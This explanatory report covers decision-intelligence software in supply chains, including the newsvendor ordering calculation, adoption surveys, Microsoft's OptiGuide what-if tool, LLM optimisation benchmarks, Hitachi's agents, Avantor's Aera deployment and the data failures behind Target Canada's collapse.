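# Decision intelligence: AI that advises people on manufacturing and supply-chain decisions

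## What decision-intelligence tools are and how they differ from automation

Decision intelligence is the practice of modelling a recurring decision explicitly, recommending or taking an action, and learning from the outcome. The term also covers software sold for this purpose. In manufacturing and supply chains, the decisions are mostly routine ones made daily or weekly: how many units to order, what price to charge, which warehouse should hold the stock, how many people to put on a shift. The software uses the company's data to propose a figure, which a planner, buyer or store manager usually then accepts, changes or ignores.

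That last step separates these tools from full automation, in which the software's decision takes effect without a person approving it first. Whether a company does better when a person makes the final decision depends on how good the software's proposal was and whether the person had relevant information that the software lacked.

### A disputed name

People in the industry disagree about what decision intelligence means. According to TechTarget's *What is decision intelligence?*, the research firm Gartner uses the term narrowly, for documenting and engineering how an organisation makes decisions, while vendors tend to use it for any set of tools that combines business reporting, AI and data science to help people decide. Gartner's usage matters because many companies consult its reports before buying software. Its 2025 webinar for IT managers, *Bridge AI and Business Outcomes With Decision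 Intelligence Trends*, describes a practice of understanding and engineering decision processes and improving their outcomes through feedback, without tying it to a particular technology.

Gartner's definition of the products has the same emphasis. *Decision Intelligence Platforms Reviews and Ratings* defines a decision intelligence platform as software for building solutions that support, automate and augment the decisions of humans or machines. The software must let people collaborate on modelling, executing and monitoring a decision, but machine learning, optimisation and AI agents are optional. On a strict reading, a program that sets out a reordering rule, runs it and audits the results could therefore qualify with very little AI, while an excellent forecasting model would not qualify on its own. In practice, the label covers a wide range of products. The 26 that Gartner lists include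 one from FICO, the credit-scoring company, one from an Italian cyber-security firm, and Nextmv, a set of tools for teams that build and test optimisation models.

A third sense comes from Lorien Pratt and Mark Zangari, who invented decision intelligence in 2010, according to Malcolm and Pratt's *The Decision Intelligence Handbook* (2023). Their version starts with a causal decision diagram, which shows possible actions on the left, desired outcomes on the right, and the chain of consequences between them, which nobody controls once the action is taken. For a shop, the action might be the size of an order, which affects how often the shelf is empty, which affects sales and leftover stock, which affects profit. Once somebody attaches data and models to the links, a computer can simulate the diagram and compare actions. *How Decision Intelligence Integrates Forecasting, AI, and Data into Complex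 Decisions* (Pratt, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) uses a case from agriculture to show forecasters where their work fits into such a diagram. Malcolm and Pratt describe the method as a hybrid of automation and human judgement. They also build and sell decision-intelligence projects, so they have a commercial interest in promoting the field.

Software that advises managers is a much older idea than decision intelligence. *A framework for management information systems*, a working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management (Gorry and Scott Morton, 1971), sorted managers' decisions by how fully a procedure for them could be written down in advance. A computer could carry out a complete procedure, and it could still help a manager when there wasn't one. Programs that gave this kind of help became known as decision support systems, a term that appeared in the title of Scott Morton's paper *Decision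 support systems* (1973). In the sense that has lasted, a decision support system recommends an action to a person who keeps the right to decide otherwise. Much of what vendors now sell as decision intelligence fits that description.

Decision-intelligence tools also descend from automation software. Gartner analyst Kjell Carlsson told SD Times that the forerunners of today's platforms, in the late 1990s and early 2000s, were called digital decisioning platforms and focused on automating decisions. They grew out of business-rules engines, which apply written if-then rules to cases such as loan applications. Today's products draw on both traditions, which is one reason a buyer can't tell from the name alone whether a person or the software will make the decision.

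### The loop, step by step

Most of the tools run through the same cycle, whatever the vendor calls it.

A decision-intelligence tool starts with data on past sales, prices, stock on the shelf, orders already on their way and suppliers' delivery times. These records come from several systems and must first be matched, a step that TechTarget calls entity resolution. If one drill has two item codes, the software treats a fast-selling product as two slow-selling ones. The choice of what to record also matters, because a tool that counts stock on the shelf but not goods in transit will order the same goods twice.

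The software uses the data to make a demand forecast, an estimate of how much of a product people will want at a given place and time. *OM Forum—Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a joint statement with contributions from 42 operations researchers, practitioners and technology leaders, describes forecasting models that use hundreds of variables, including promotions, weather and season. To order stock, the company also needs to know how far demand might differ from the forecast.

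An optimiser then searches for the plan that best meets an objective within a set of constraints, both of which people have to supply. The objective might be the lowest expected cost, and the constraints might include warehouse space, a budget and a supplier's minimum order. According to the *OM Forum* statement, managers still decide which objectives matter, check whether the model's assumptions fit the current situation, and make exceptions when conditions change.

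This sequence of forecasting first and then optimising is the standard design, but better forecasts do not always yield proportionally better decisions. The plan depends on all the forecasts together, and small errors can switch it from one option to another. Some researchers therefore train the forecasting model directly on the cost of the resulting decisions. The *OM Forum* statement reports lower costs in tasks such as allocating inventory, but the training takes a great deal of computing and the resulting models tend to serve one narrow task. They are also harder to interpret, because their output may be a useful input to the optimiser without being an accurate estimate of demand, and a planner who treats it as one will misjudge it. Other designs drop the separate forecast and learn to make planning decisions directly from supply and demand data, or learn a reordering policy by trial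 and error in simulation.

A decision-intelligence tool gives the planner a recommendation, such as to order 113 units, move 40 to the northern warehouse, or cut the price by a fifth. Planners often want to know why, or what would happen if a shipment came late. Answering such questions used to take a data science team, but language models now let planners ask them in ordinary words. The planner then follows the recommendation or overrides it by changing or replacing it. Adherence is the share of recommendations that people follow. It doesn't by itself show whether the software or the planners' judgement is good, because people can reject sound advice (algorithm aversion) or accept bad advice without adequate checking (automation bias).

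The decision takes effect only when it enters the company's ordering system and a purchase order goes to the supplier. According to the *OM Forum* statement, fitting the algorithm into old business software and unwritten habits is harder for many firms than training it.

The loop ends with the outcome, which includes what sold, what was left and what it cost. To learn from the loop, a company has to store the recommendation alongside the planner's action, and preferably the planner's reason. If it keeps only the final order, it can retrain its forecast but can't tell whether its planners' changes were worth making. It also needs someone to monitor the model, which can get worse without any visible fault as buying habits diverge from its training data.

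### From advice to automation

The loop can run with different degrees of human involvement, and four arrangements cover most of the range. In the first, the software supplies information, such as a forecast or a low-stock warning, and a person decides what to do. In the second, the software proposes a specific action and a person approves it before it takes effect. In the third, the software acts and a person reviews the results later, perhaps looking only at the unusual cases. In the fourth, the software acts alone.

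A simple way to distinguish these arrangements is to ask what happens when the planner is ill. If a person must decide or approve, no order goes out. If a person only reviews orders afterwards, the order goes out and any mistake stands until somebody notices it. Full automation therefore begins when review comes only afterwards, even though a person still has a part in the process. Product descriptions blur this boundary because the usual phrase "support, augment and automate" covers the whole range. The boundary also matters in law, which can treat a decision differently depending on whether a person took a real part in it.

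An approval step can also involve less human review than it appears to. A buyer who has to clear 2,000 proposed orders before lunch is allowed to change any of them but has time to read very few. This is formally the second arrangement, but it works much like the third.

The advice on which decisions to automate is fairly consistent. Carlsson told SD Times that full automation should be reserved for low-risk, highly standardised decisions, such as small loans or instant car insurance quotes. In supply chains, according to Gartner research reported by MHL News, there is more room to automate replenishment (deciding when and how much to reorder) and the ranking of customers' orders, while network design and inventory policy still call for human judgement. Gartner (2025) likewise presented autonomous planning as a way to take routine tasks off planners and leave them the complex ones. Whoever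 sets the inventory policy decides how bad an empty shelf is compared with a full stockroom, and every automatic reorder applies that judgement. When replenishment is fully automated, people therefore make fewer decisions, but a mistake in the policy is repeated across thousands of orders.

### A worked example: one order and one piece of news

A small calculation shows what a recommendation contains and when a person should change it. A shop buys a product for 4, sells it for 10, and clears leftovers at the end of the season for 2 each. Each unit of unmet demand costs the shop 6 in lost margin (10 − 4), and each leftover unit costs it 2 (4 − 2). The demand forecast for the season is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20.

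Ordering 100 looks natural, but it is too few, because a missing unit hurts three times as much as a spare one. Suppose the shop has Q units on order and considers one more. Write F(Q) for the probability that demand turns out to be Q or less. In that case the extra unit goes unsold and loses 2; otherwise it sells and earns 6. The extra unit is worth ordering as long as

6 × (1 − F(Q)) > 2 × F(Q),

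and the two sides are equal when F(Q) = 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. The best order is therefore the one that covers 75% of demand outcomes. On a normal curve that point lies 0.6745 standard deviations above the mean, so the order is 100 + 0.6745 × 20 = 113.49, or about 113 units. Operations researchers know this as the newsvendor problem, after the seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

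Now a colleague in marketing tells the planner that a promotion is coming. It would raise mean demand to 130, and we assume for simplicity that the spread stays at 20. The same rule gives 130 + 13.49 = 143.49, or about 143 units. The software has no data on the promotion, so it still recommends 113. Relevant information that the person has and the software lacks, such as the planner's news, is called private information.

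Whether to act on a tool's advice depends on how reliable the advice is. The expected cost of an order is 6 times the expected number of units short plus 2 times the expected number left over, and the normal distribution gives both.

| Order | Promotion | Expected units short | Expected units left over | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | does not happen | 3.0 | 16.5 | 50.8 |
| 113 | happens | 18.8 | 2.3 | 117.4 |
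| 143 | does not happen | 0.1 | 43.6 | 87.8 |
| 143 | happens | 3.0 | 16.5 | 50.8 |

If the promotion is real, the larger order saves 117.4 − 50.8 = 66.6. If it is not, the larger order loses 87.8 − 50.8 = 37.0. If p is the planner's probability that the promotion will happen, the override lowers the expected cost when 66.6 × p > 37.0 × (1 − p), or when p is above 37.0 / 103.6, about 36%. The planner can act on news that is more likely wrong than right, because missing a real promotion costs more than ordering for one that doesn't happen. The threshold would change with different margins.

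The planner can also choose an order between 113 and 143 units. If the planner thinks the promotion has a 50% chance of happening, the best order is about 133 units. Its expected cost is about 64, compared with 69 for ordering 143 and 84 for ordering 113. It would be better still to enter the promotion in the software, if the software allows it, so that the forecast accounts for it.

News of this size can matter more than extra forecast precision. The *OM Forum* statement points out that it makes little difference whether predicted demand is 63.5 or 65.3 units when the product ships in cases of 24. If the shop in the example had to order in such cases, it would order five (120 units), even if the forecast mean were 98 or 102, while the promotion would raise the order to six.

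Store managers use similar knowledge in staffing. They often override the shift schedules that software produces, and research reviewed in the *OM Forum* statement associates these changes with better labour productivity. The managers know local conditions and what each employee can do, especially new hires, about whom the software has little data. They also know which constraints are flexible. Many final schedules include shifts outside employees' recorded availability, presumably because someone marked as unavailable on Saturday will sometimes come in when asked. The association doesn't establish whether the overrides raised productivity or better managers simply override more.

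Judging an override afterwards is hard, partly because sales records don't show unmet demand. Suppose a planner raises an order from 113 to 143 and the shop sells 128. The larger order added 15 sales worth 90 in margin and left 15 unsold units that cost 30, so the override earned 60. If the planner had left the order at 113 and the shop had sold out, the records would show 113 sales, and nobody could tell whether customers wanted 114 or 150. An order that proved too large is therefore easier to evaluate than one that proved too small. One season is also weak evidence, because a bad override can make money by luck.

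### How common each arrangement is

In the 2025 and 2026 surveys, managers mostly reported their spending, preferences and expectations, rather than who made the decisions. Nearly all of the surveys also came from organisations with a commercial interest in the subject.

Gartner, which sells research and advice to both buyers and makers of technology, surveyed 243 senior leaders at organisations with annual revenue of at least $500 million between 11 November and 18 December 2025. *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 83% of the organisations had spent at least $3 million on automating supply chain planning. Gartner also forecasts that by 2030 only 5% of organisations introducing some planning automation will make at least 10% of their planning decisions autonomously. Organisations can evidently spend heavily on automation while people still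 make almost all the decisions.

Gartner's other forecasts are harder to reconcile with this one. In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that 60% of supply chain disruptions would be resolved without human intervention by 2031. Disruptions differ from planning decisions, but a late shipment usually forces a change of plan, so it is not obvious how software could handle most disruptions but so few planning decisions. In the 2025 webinar, Gartner also predicted that AI agents would augment or automate half of all business decisions by 2027. That prediction is broad because "augment" covers every decision where a person reads a recommendation and then chooses. Forecasts like these are best read as an analyst firm's opinions. Gartner's survey evidence points to slow change. Of 140 senior supply chain leaders whom Gartner (2026) questioned in November 2025, only 17% were pursuing an immediate redesign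 of their processes around AI.

The most direct evidence on who should have the final say comes from a January 2026 survey of 514 retail, manufacturing, wholesale and supply chain leaders. The polling firm Researchscape ran it for RELEX, which sells forecasting and planning software to retailers and manufacturers. RELEX (2026) reported that 54% preferred AI to make recommendations while people finalise the decisions, and that 10% would trust AI to make fully independent supply chain decisions. The 54% figure measures preference, not how many companies work that way. The 10% figure is harder to interpret because RELEX describes it inconsistently. *Supply chain AI in 2026* (RELEX, 2026), a commentary on the same survey, describes this group in one place as trusting AI with critical decisions without human review, and in another as comfortable letting it make some decisions alone, which takes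 less trust. The commentary also calls human approval a "middle step" and says the real return will come from automation, as one would expect from a company whose software can both recommend decisions and automate them. Because RELEX would like its customers to automate more, its finding that most leaders prefer human approval is a little more believable.

The closest thing to a measurement of actual use is a study by the Association for Supply Chain Management and the Digital Supply Chain Institute, which rated AI use in 13 supply chain functions from 1 (no use) to 5 (fully autonomous execution). MHL News' *Workforce Readiness is Bottleneck for Supply Chain AI Adoption* reports an average of 1.94, with demand planning highest at 2.28 and supply and inventory planning at 2.12. These averages could combine a few heavily automated companies with many that use no AI. The study names an unprepared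 workforce as the main obstacle. The association has a commercial interest in that finding because it sells training and certificates, but it has less reason to bias the usage scores.

Kinaxis, another seller of planning software, sponsored a larger survey by the research firm IDC, covering more than 2,000 supply chain leaders in nine markets. Kinaxis announced in August 2026 that 6% described their supply chains as autonomous at scale and 41% expected theirs to be within one to two years. That would be a remarkably fast increase, and only 12% said that governance of AI planning was fully embedded in their operations. The consultancy Capgemini, which sells companies help with such projects, asked 1,000 senior executives a similar question about a longer period, and they were less optimistic. MHL News' *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations* reported that 25% expected fully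 automated supply chains within three to five years, down from 37% a year earlier, and that 84% said people must keep the authority to validate decisions generated by AI.

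## Microsoft's cloud supply chain: questioning a plan in plain language

Planners who have the final say over a plan can use that power well only if they can find out why the software proposed it. Microsoft faced this problem in the supply chain for Azure, its cloud computing business, which runs on servers in hundreds of data centres. It built OptiGuide, which lets planners question the optimiser's plan in ordinary English. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) explained the design, and *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) reported on the technology in daily use.

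### The plan and the people who check it

Microsoft expands Azure by adding clusters, which are sets of servers that go into a data centre together. For each cluster that a business group requests, the optimiser chooses a hardware supplier, the day the cluster arrives (its dock date) and the row of floor tiles it will occupy. It searches for the plan with the lowest total cost, which includes shipping and charges for docking earlier or later than the ideal date and for leaving a request unmet. The plan must also satisfy many constraints. For example, each cluster must come from a single supplier that will have the stock in time, and a data centre can take in only a limited number of racks a day. In 2023 the input data was about 500 megabytes, and the optimiser produced a new plan every hour.

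Planners then confirm that the plan meets business needs, or override parts of it. They know the business, but they didn't build the optimiser, and the plan lists decisions without the reasons for them. A cluster's dock date may slip by a week because a different cluster, which would have cost more to delay, took the last unloading capacity. Nobody can see that from one line of the plan, so planners asked the engineers, who often had to write extra code and run the optimiser again. According to Li and colleagues, a single what-if question used to occupy more than three operators and an on-call engineer. Simchi-Levi and colleagues say that a satisfactory answer could take days.

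### From a question to a second plan

What-if analysis means changing one assumption, planning again and comparing the results. With OptiGuide, the planner types the question and software does the rest.

OptiGuide first assembles a prompt for the language model, containing the planner's question, example questions with the correct code, and instructions for using functions that engineers have written. The examples show the language model how to express a question in code for this particular optimiser, so the model doesn't need to be retrained. The language model then writes a few lines of code. A component called the safeguard checks the code and, if it fails, either requests a corrected version or shows the planner an error message. If the code passes, the optimiser runs again with the change in place, and the language model turns the output into a written answer. For a simple factual question,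 such as how much stock a supplier has, the code queries a database instead.

Take the question "What if this warehouse closes for a week?" In simplified notation, let x(c, w, t) be 1 if cluster c leaves warehouse w on day t, and 0 if it doesn't. The language model has to write the equivalent of

x(c, W, t) = 0 for every cluster c and every day t of that week,

where W is the warehouse in question. The rest of the mathematical model stays as it was. The optimiser now finds the cheapest plan that ships nothing from W during the week. If the original plan cost C₀ and the new one costs C₁, the closure costs C₁ − C₀. This difference can't be negative when the optimiser has found the cheapest plan both times, because an extra constraint only removes options. An apparent saving therefore means that something else changed between the two runs, such as the hourly data. The difference may also include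 charges for clusters that no longer arrive at all, so a planner should look at the new plan as well as its cost.

Li and colleagues published a small example with complete data, in which a coffee company buys beans from three suppliers, roasts them at two roasteries and sells them in three cafés. A planner asks what would happen if supplier 1 could not ship to roastery 2. The lowest possible cost is 2,470, and one plan with that cost sends 80 units along that route. Closing the route raises the lowest possible cost by 290, to 2,760. The 80 units now go through roastery 1, which adds 80 to the cost of beans and 320 to delivery but saves 110 on roasting.

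OptiGuide answers some "why" questions in the same way. If a planner asks why supplier 1 serves roastery 2, the system forbids that route, runs the optimiser again and reports that the alternative costs 290 more. The planner learns how much the route saves, but not necessarily which constraint or price accounts for the saving.

The second plan is only for comparison. A wrong answer can mislead the planner, but it won't send servers to the wrong place unless the planner acts on it.

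### Which errors the optimiser prevents

The cost figures come from the optimiser because language models are unreliable at solving large planning problems by reasoning in text. *OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten standard types of problem and found that text-only reasoning became less robust as the problems grew more complex. A language model working alone might give a convincing cost for a plan that exceeds a data centre's capacity, whereas an optimiser calculates the cost of a plan that satisfies every constraint in the mathematical model.

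The arrangement also keeps most company data away from the language model, which may run on another firm's computers. The model still receives the optimiser's output to write the answer, so Li and colleagues' claim that the company's data never reach it seems too strong.

The optimiser can't check whether the code matches what the planner meant. Li and colleagues discuss the question "Can we dock demand xc132 fifteen days earlier?", which could mean fifteen days before today, before the planned date or before the deadline. Each reading leads to valid code and an exact cost, but only one is what the planner meant. Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest training planners to ask more precise questions, or having the system ask them what they mean.

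Li and colleagues also saw code that ran smoothly but was completely wrong, for instance because it failed to match a name. Suppose the data list a warehouse as "WH-07" and the code looks for "WH-7". The constraint meant to close the warehouse then applies to nothing, so the optimiser returns the old plan and the planner reads that closing the warehouse would cost nothing. Someone who knows that the warehouse is busy will doubt this, but a planner who asked because they had no idea what the effect would be may well believe it.

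### How often the translation was right

To measure accuracy, Li and colleagues set up five planning problems, including the coffee company problem, facility placement and worker assignment. They wrote templates such as "What if we prohibit shipping from X to Y?", filled in different names and had GPT reword some of the questions. The language model had three attempts if its code crashed. An answer counted as correct if the result was right, even if the code differed from the reference code. The researchers grouped the questions into sets, usually of 10 to 30 variations on one question, and the model passed a set only if it answered every question correctly.

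GPT-4 passed 59% of the sets when the prompt contained no examples and 93% when it contained ten examples of the same type of question. When the ten examples came from other types of question, it passed 80% to 84%, depending on how the researchers chose them. Accuracy therefore depended partly on whether someone had anticipated the type of question a planner would ask.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues reported around 90% accuracy for the system in use in 2025, which still ran on GPT-4. Some of their test questions had bad grammar, and some were unusual for the subject. Microsoft introduced the system gradually, starting with the most common what-if questions and telling planners which types it supported. It monitored accuracy and planned to support more types over time. This approach was sensible because, in the earlier results, the language model handled familiar questions best.

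Planners reportedly got answers in minutes instead of days, and the system saved them an estimated 23% of the time they spent investigating the plan. A related tool, which explains how the demand plan has changed since the previous version, cut about a week's work to minutes. Three of the chapter's four authors work at Microsoft, and they don't explain how they arrived at the 23% or give figures on whether planners' overrides improved or Azure's costs fell. Because roughly one answer in ten is wrong, a planner would do well to check a surprising answer with an engineer before using it to override the plan.

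### Can a language model write the whole mathematical model?

OptiGuide makes a small change to a mathematical model that specialists have already built and tested. In a more ambitious system, a planner would describe a new problem in words and the language model would write the entire mathematical model. In 2025, Simchi-Levi and colleagues judged that the technology could do this for simple supply chains but not reliably for complex industrial ones, and that there were no adequate tools for checking the result.

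Later tests give very different results for small and large problems. For *OptiMind*, a project that includes some of OptiGuide's creators, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 three well-known sets of short written problems. It solved 82% to 88% of them at the first attempt, and 83% to 90% when it could see its code's output and revise the code over five rounds. Earlier studies had reported much lower scores for strong models, partly because the tests were faulty. Specialists who reviewed the three sets found that 41% to 51% of the problems in each needed correction or clarification. Language models also tended to repeat certain mistakes, such as confusing incoming and outgoing stock or leaving out a capacity limit.

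Many test problems have between 4 and 120 variables and constraints, while real planning models can have thousands or even a million. In *Constructing Industrial-Scale Optimization Modeling Benchmark*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) described in words 223 real models from a library that specialists use for testing optimisers. In *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried newer language models on this collection in September. At the first attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 41%, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 39% and GPT-5.5 solved 29%. The same three solved 90% to 96% of the problems in a simple textbook set. An answer had to match the best possible value to within about one part in a million, so a plan that cost 0.1% more than the best one would count as a failure, although most companies would be very happy with it. Stronger language models have come out since then, so current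 ones may do considerably better.

Language models also often misidentify the problem they need to solve. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test from Alibaba, describes problems as a manager would, without mathematical terms. In one of them, a workshop cuts customers' orders from rolls of material. Minimising waste, the goal in the textbook version of this problem, is the lowest of the manager's four priorities. The workshop has room for only three rolls, fetching another takes 30 minutes, and orders arrive throughout the day with deadlines of 50 or 70 minutes. A good solution therefore holds some orders back so that it can cut several from the same roll. The best language model in the test, Claude Sonnet 4, scored about 2.9 out of 5 overall but only about 1.65 for the correctness of its mathematical models. All the language models scored better on whether their code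 matched their own mathematical model. They often modelled the wrong problem and then coded that model faithfully, an error that OptiGuide's optimiser can't detect either. The test included no language models from OpenAI or Google, but *OptiVerse*, a set of 1,000 problems from a wider range of fields, found a similar weakness in theirs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 struggled to exceed 27% on its hardest problems, and faulty modelling logic was the main cause of error.

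The 2025 judgement on complex industrial models still held in the tests published up to September 2026, although language models had become good at small problems. Checking remains a serious obstacle because a company with a new problem has no known answer to compare the result with, as researchers do with a benchmark. In its *Call for Contributions* (2026), Imperial College London asks specialists for harder modelling problems, which should make the tests more informative but won't help companies check their own cases. Adding constraints to a proven mathematical model is a safer use of the technology. *EvoOpt-LLM* (2026) takes this approach with industrial planning models and reports that it can reliably add new business rules without changing the original objective.

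### Hitachi's team of agents

Newer systems use language models for a wider range of work. *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (Lee, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Hitachi America that divides the work among several agents, which are language models with their own instructions and software tools. A coordinator interprets the planner's question and passes parts of it to specialist agents. Some work freely, writing database queries, drawing charts or suggesting why a shop is doing badly. Others run fixed procedures designed by experts, for example to calculate standard performance measures or choose a better forecasting method. These procedures leave the calculations to conventional software, as OptiGuide does with its optimiser.

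Hitachi's what-if analysis simulates the effect of a change but, unlike OptiGuide's second run, doesn't search for the best plan. In one example, the system replaced a shop's demand forecast, simulated the supply chain with the old and new forecasts, and found that the new one avoided a stock-out. The system had picked out that shop in a review of ten, all of which were already meeting at least 98% of demand against a target of 90%. It still suggested reworking the forecasts for five of them, citing poor forecast accuracy and excessive safety stock. A planner would have to decide whether that was worth the effort.

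The researchers tested the system on a simulated chain with one supplier, one warehouse and ten shops, using 100 questions and five runs. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the team of agents scored 90%. A single agent that held all the instructions scored 93%, but it needed more than three times as much input text, so it costs more to run. With GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, both designs scored about 66%. Many failures came from technical faults such as badly formatted dates, and the published examples ended in error messages that a planner would notice.

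These scores include half marks, and the team of agents earned full marks on only 82% of the questions. Another language model marked the responses for relevance, completeness and whether they addressed the question. A human expert fully agreed with its marks in 17 of 20 cases, but Lee and colleagues accept that it may misjudge plausible wrong answers. The 90% is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than OptiGuide's 93%, for which the researchers compared each answer with a known result.

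## Stock decisions at Avantor and Target Canada: approved recommendations and faulty data

Avantor, which supplies materials and equipment to laboratories and drug makers, uses a decision-intelligence platform from Aera Technology. OptiGuide and Hitachi's agents help planners understand a plan, while Aera's software proposes a specific stock transfer or order change, which a planner or buyer approves or rejects. Logistics Viewpoints' *How Avantor and Aera Technology Are Operationalizing Decision Intelligence* summarizes a talk about the project that Jared Guckenberger, Avantor's vice president for global supply chain, gave at an industry forum in February 2026.

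Avantor has 40 distribution centres, sells 250,000 different products a year and handles more than 10 million purchase and customer orders. It had too much of some products, too little of others, and some ageing stock. The software was meant to make thousands of routine decisions that people had no time for, rather than to make cleverer ones.

### Avantor's three decisions

The first decision is whether to move slow-selling stock to a distribution centre where customers want it. Avantor's planners used to work this out by hand about once a month, and only for the most important items. The distribution centres were also reluctant to spend days loading trucks. The software now looks for such stock twice a week and proposes moves. When a planner approves one, the software creates the transfer order in SAP, the business system that holds Avantor's stock and order records.

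Many of these moves are small. Guckenberger had to explain to the distribution centres why it made sense to spend $15 on a parcel to avoid losing $1,000 of inventory. Ignoring labour costs, such a move pays if it raises the chance of selling the goods by more than 1.5 percentage points (15 / 1,000). A planner who rebalances stock once a month is unlikely to look for such moves.

Avantor also has to cancel purchase orders when its customers change their minds and it no longer needs the goods. Avantor used to take two or three weeks to respond. Each week, the software now searches for orders to cancel and emails the suppliers, many of which have no electronic link for exchanging orders. It reads and summarises their replies, and a buyer then accepts or rejects each cancellation. The process now takes about a week or less.

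The third decision is whether to bring a delivery forward. When current supply and demand data indicate a shortage, the software emails the supplier to ask whether the goods could arrive a certain number of days sooner. The supplier can agree, refuse or offer part of the order. The buyer sees the answer, considers the extra cost and confirms the change. Avantor now tries to act before shortages occur instead of reacting to them, as it used to.

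In both decisions that involve suppliers, the software writes to the supplier before the buyer decides. This spares buyers from considering changes that the supplier would refuse. But nobody approves the message, so faulty data could cause the software to send hundreds of pointless requests before a buyer noticed.

### What the $300,000 measures

According to Logistics Viewpoints, the cancellation tool saved $300,000 in incoming purchase orders within one or two weeks, while only a small group was using it. The figure comes from the customer, who was sharing a stage with an Aera representative, and there was no comparison group. When someone asked whether Avantor had run the new system alongside an old one, Guckenberger replied that the company had no old system. Avantor could still have introduced the software in some distribution centres before others and compared the results.

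The figure also seems to be the value of goods that Avantor didn't buy, which is different from profit. If the goods would have been thrown away, cancelling them saves nearly the full amount. If Avantor would have sold them three months later, and holding stock costs 20% of its value a year, the saving is only about $15,000 (300,000 × 0.20 × 0.25). Cancelling an order for goods that customers turn out to need could lose money, but it would still add to the total. A more useful report would compare the cancelled orders with any shortages that followed and include how many recommendations the buyers rejected.

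Aera Technology's undated podcast page *Decision Intelligence* describes Avantor as just beginning this work, and Guckenberger said that 62 improvements were still waiting.

### How wrong data got into Target Canada's software

Target Canada is an older and much better documented case. The American discount chain Target opened its first Canadian stores in March 2013 and put the business into creditor protection in January 2015. Castaldo's *The Last Days of Target*, published by Canadian Business a year after the collapse, reconstructs what happened from interviews with close to 30 former employees.

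In the United States, Target used its own software, which it had refined over many years. Adapting it to handle Canadian dollars and French text would have taken too long, so Target Canada bought SAP and gave itself about two years to get it running. SAP stored the details of every product and passed them to separate programs for forecasting, replenishment and running the warehouses, so a mistake in one entry could affect all of them.

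Staff had to enter about 75,000 products on a rigid schedule. Young merchandising assistants with a few weeks' training did much of the work, relying on what suppliers told them. One former employee recalled that "nobody told them it had to be right". The assistants entered inches instead of centimetres, put length where width should be, used the wrong currency and left out important information. SAP could have flagged some of these errors, but Target Canada hadn't yet set up the checks.

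A box 4 inches wide is about 10 centimetres wide. If the software reads the 4 as centimetres, it calculates that 30 boxes fit side by side on a 120-centimetre shelf, when only 11 do. If it is set to refill any shelf that is less than half full, it will request more boxes even when there is no room for them. The same mistake in all three dimensions makes the box appear to have about a sixteenth of its real volume (2.54³ ≈ 16.4), which may help explain why some goods from overseas didn't fit into shipping containers as expected.

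Target's investigators estimated that the information in the system was accurate about 30% of the time, compared with 98% to 99% in the United States. It isn't clear whether they counted individual entries, in which case most entries were wrong, or products with no errors, in which case the error rate per entry could have been much lower. For example, if each product had 50 entries and errors were independent, an error rate of 2.4% per entry would leave about 30% of products fully correct (0.976⁵⁰ ≈ 0.30).

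In the autumn of 2012, Target Canada stopped its normal merchandising work so that staff could check every product entry with suppliers by hand. One buyer might have 1,500 products with 50 to 80 entries each, or 75,000 to 120,000 entries in total. The check took two weeks instead of the planned one. It removed the worst errors, but many remained when the stores opened.

Some of the remaining errors stopped goods from moving. If an employee recorded 1,000 toothbrushes as ten boxes of 100 and the supplier sent four boxes of 250, the warehouse software couldn't process the delivery, and workers put it aside. Lead times may have been wrong too. One former employee said that some large suppliers mistook the date goods were due at the warehouse for the date to ship them, so the goods kept arriving late. Target Canada discovered this only in 2014. Other former employees said that it had little effect.

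Other retailers also had bad product data. In Britain, GS1 UK's *Data Crunch Report 2009* compared the records of four large supermarket chains with those of four major suppliers and found inconsistencies in well over 80% of instances. The supermarkets kept trading partly because their staff found missing data and corrected errors by hand. Target Canada's new employees had much less experience to draw on.

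### The replenishment switch

When the first three stores opened, the automatic replenishment system performed so badly that Target Canada's president, Tony Fisher, turned it off. Employees had to check every shelf themselves until the system came back later that year. Head office often saw products listed as in stock when the shelves were empty.

In 2014 a small group of employees found one reason for this. The replenishment software had a feature that told the distribution centres to send more of a product when a store ran out, and some of the business analysts in charge of the feature were switching it off. Target judged these analysts by the percentage of their products that were in stock, and a vice-president phoned them when the figure was low. With the feature off, the software no longer reported a missing product as out of stock.

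Suppose an analyst was responsible for 200 products and 40 had run out, so the true in-stock rate was 80%. The analyst could raise the reported rate to 100% by switching off replenishment for those 40, but the distribution centres would then get no signal to send the products that customers couldn't find. According to one former employee, the analysts wanted to stay out of trouble and didn't really understand the implications. Two people involved in the discovery thought that some of the switching off might have been human error with unfamiliar software.

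Mark Schindele, who had replaced Fisher, ordered the feature turned back on, and managers saw for the first time how low the in-stock rates were. A team then built a tool that showed when somebody turned replenishment off and whether there was a good reason, such as the product being seasonal. For some products, the analysts lost access to the controls.

### How much of the failure was due to software

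Human decisions, not software, caused Target Canada's huge over-ordering in its first year. The company had bought a forecasting program, but it needed years of sales history, which new stores didn't have. Buyers instead used projections from the American headquarters, where forecasters had treated the Canadian stores like established American ones. Some buyers also believed suppliers who told them that Target would sell twice as much as Zellers, the chain whose sites it had taken over. The warehouses filled up because people had ordered too much and errors in the data kept the goods from leaving.

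Target's property deal left little time to fix any of this. It had paid $1.8 billion for the Zellers leases in 2011 and planned to open 124 stores by the end of 2013. Waiting would have meant paying rent on empty buildings, so it kept opening stores before it had fixed the first ones. Many of the sites were also poor, and Fortune (2015) listed location first among the reasons for the failure. Wahba (2015) blamed supply-chain problems for high prices as well as empty shelves. Accenture, which had worked on the SAP system, said that it had installed the system successfully and that an independent review had found no connection between its work and these problems.

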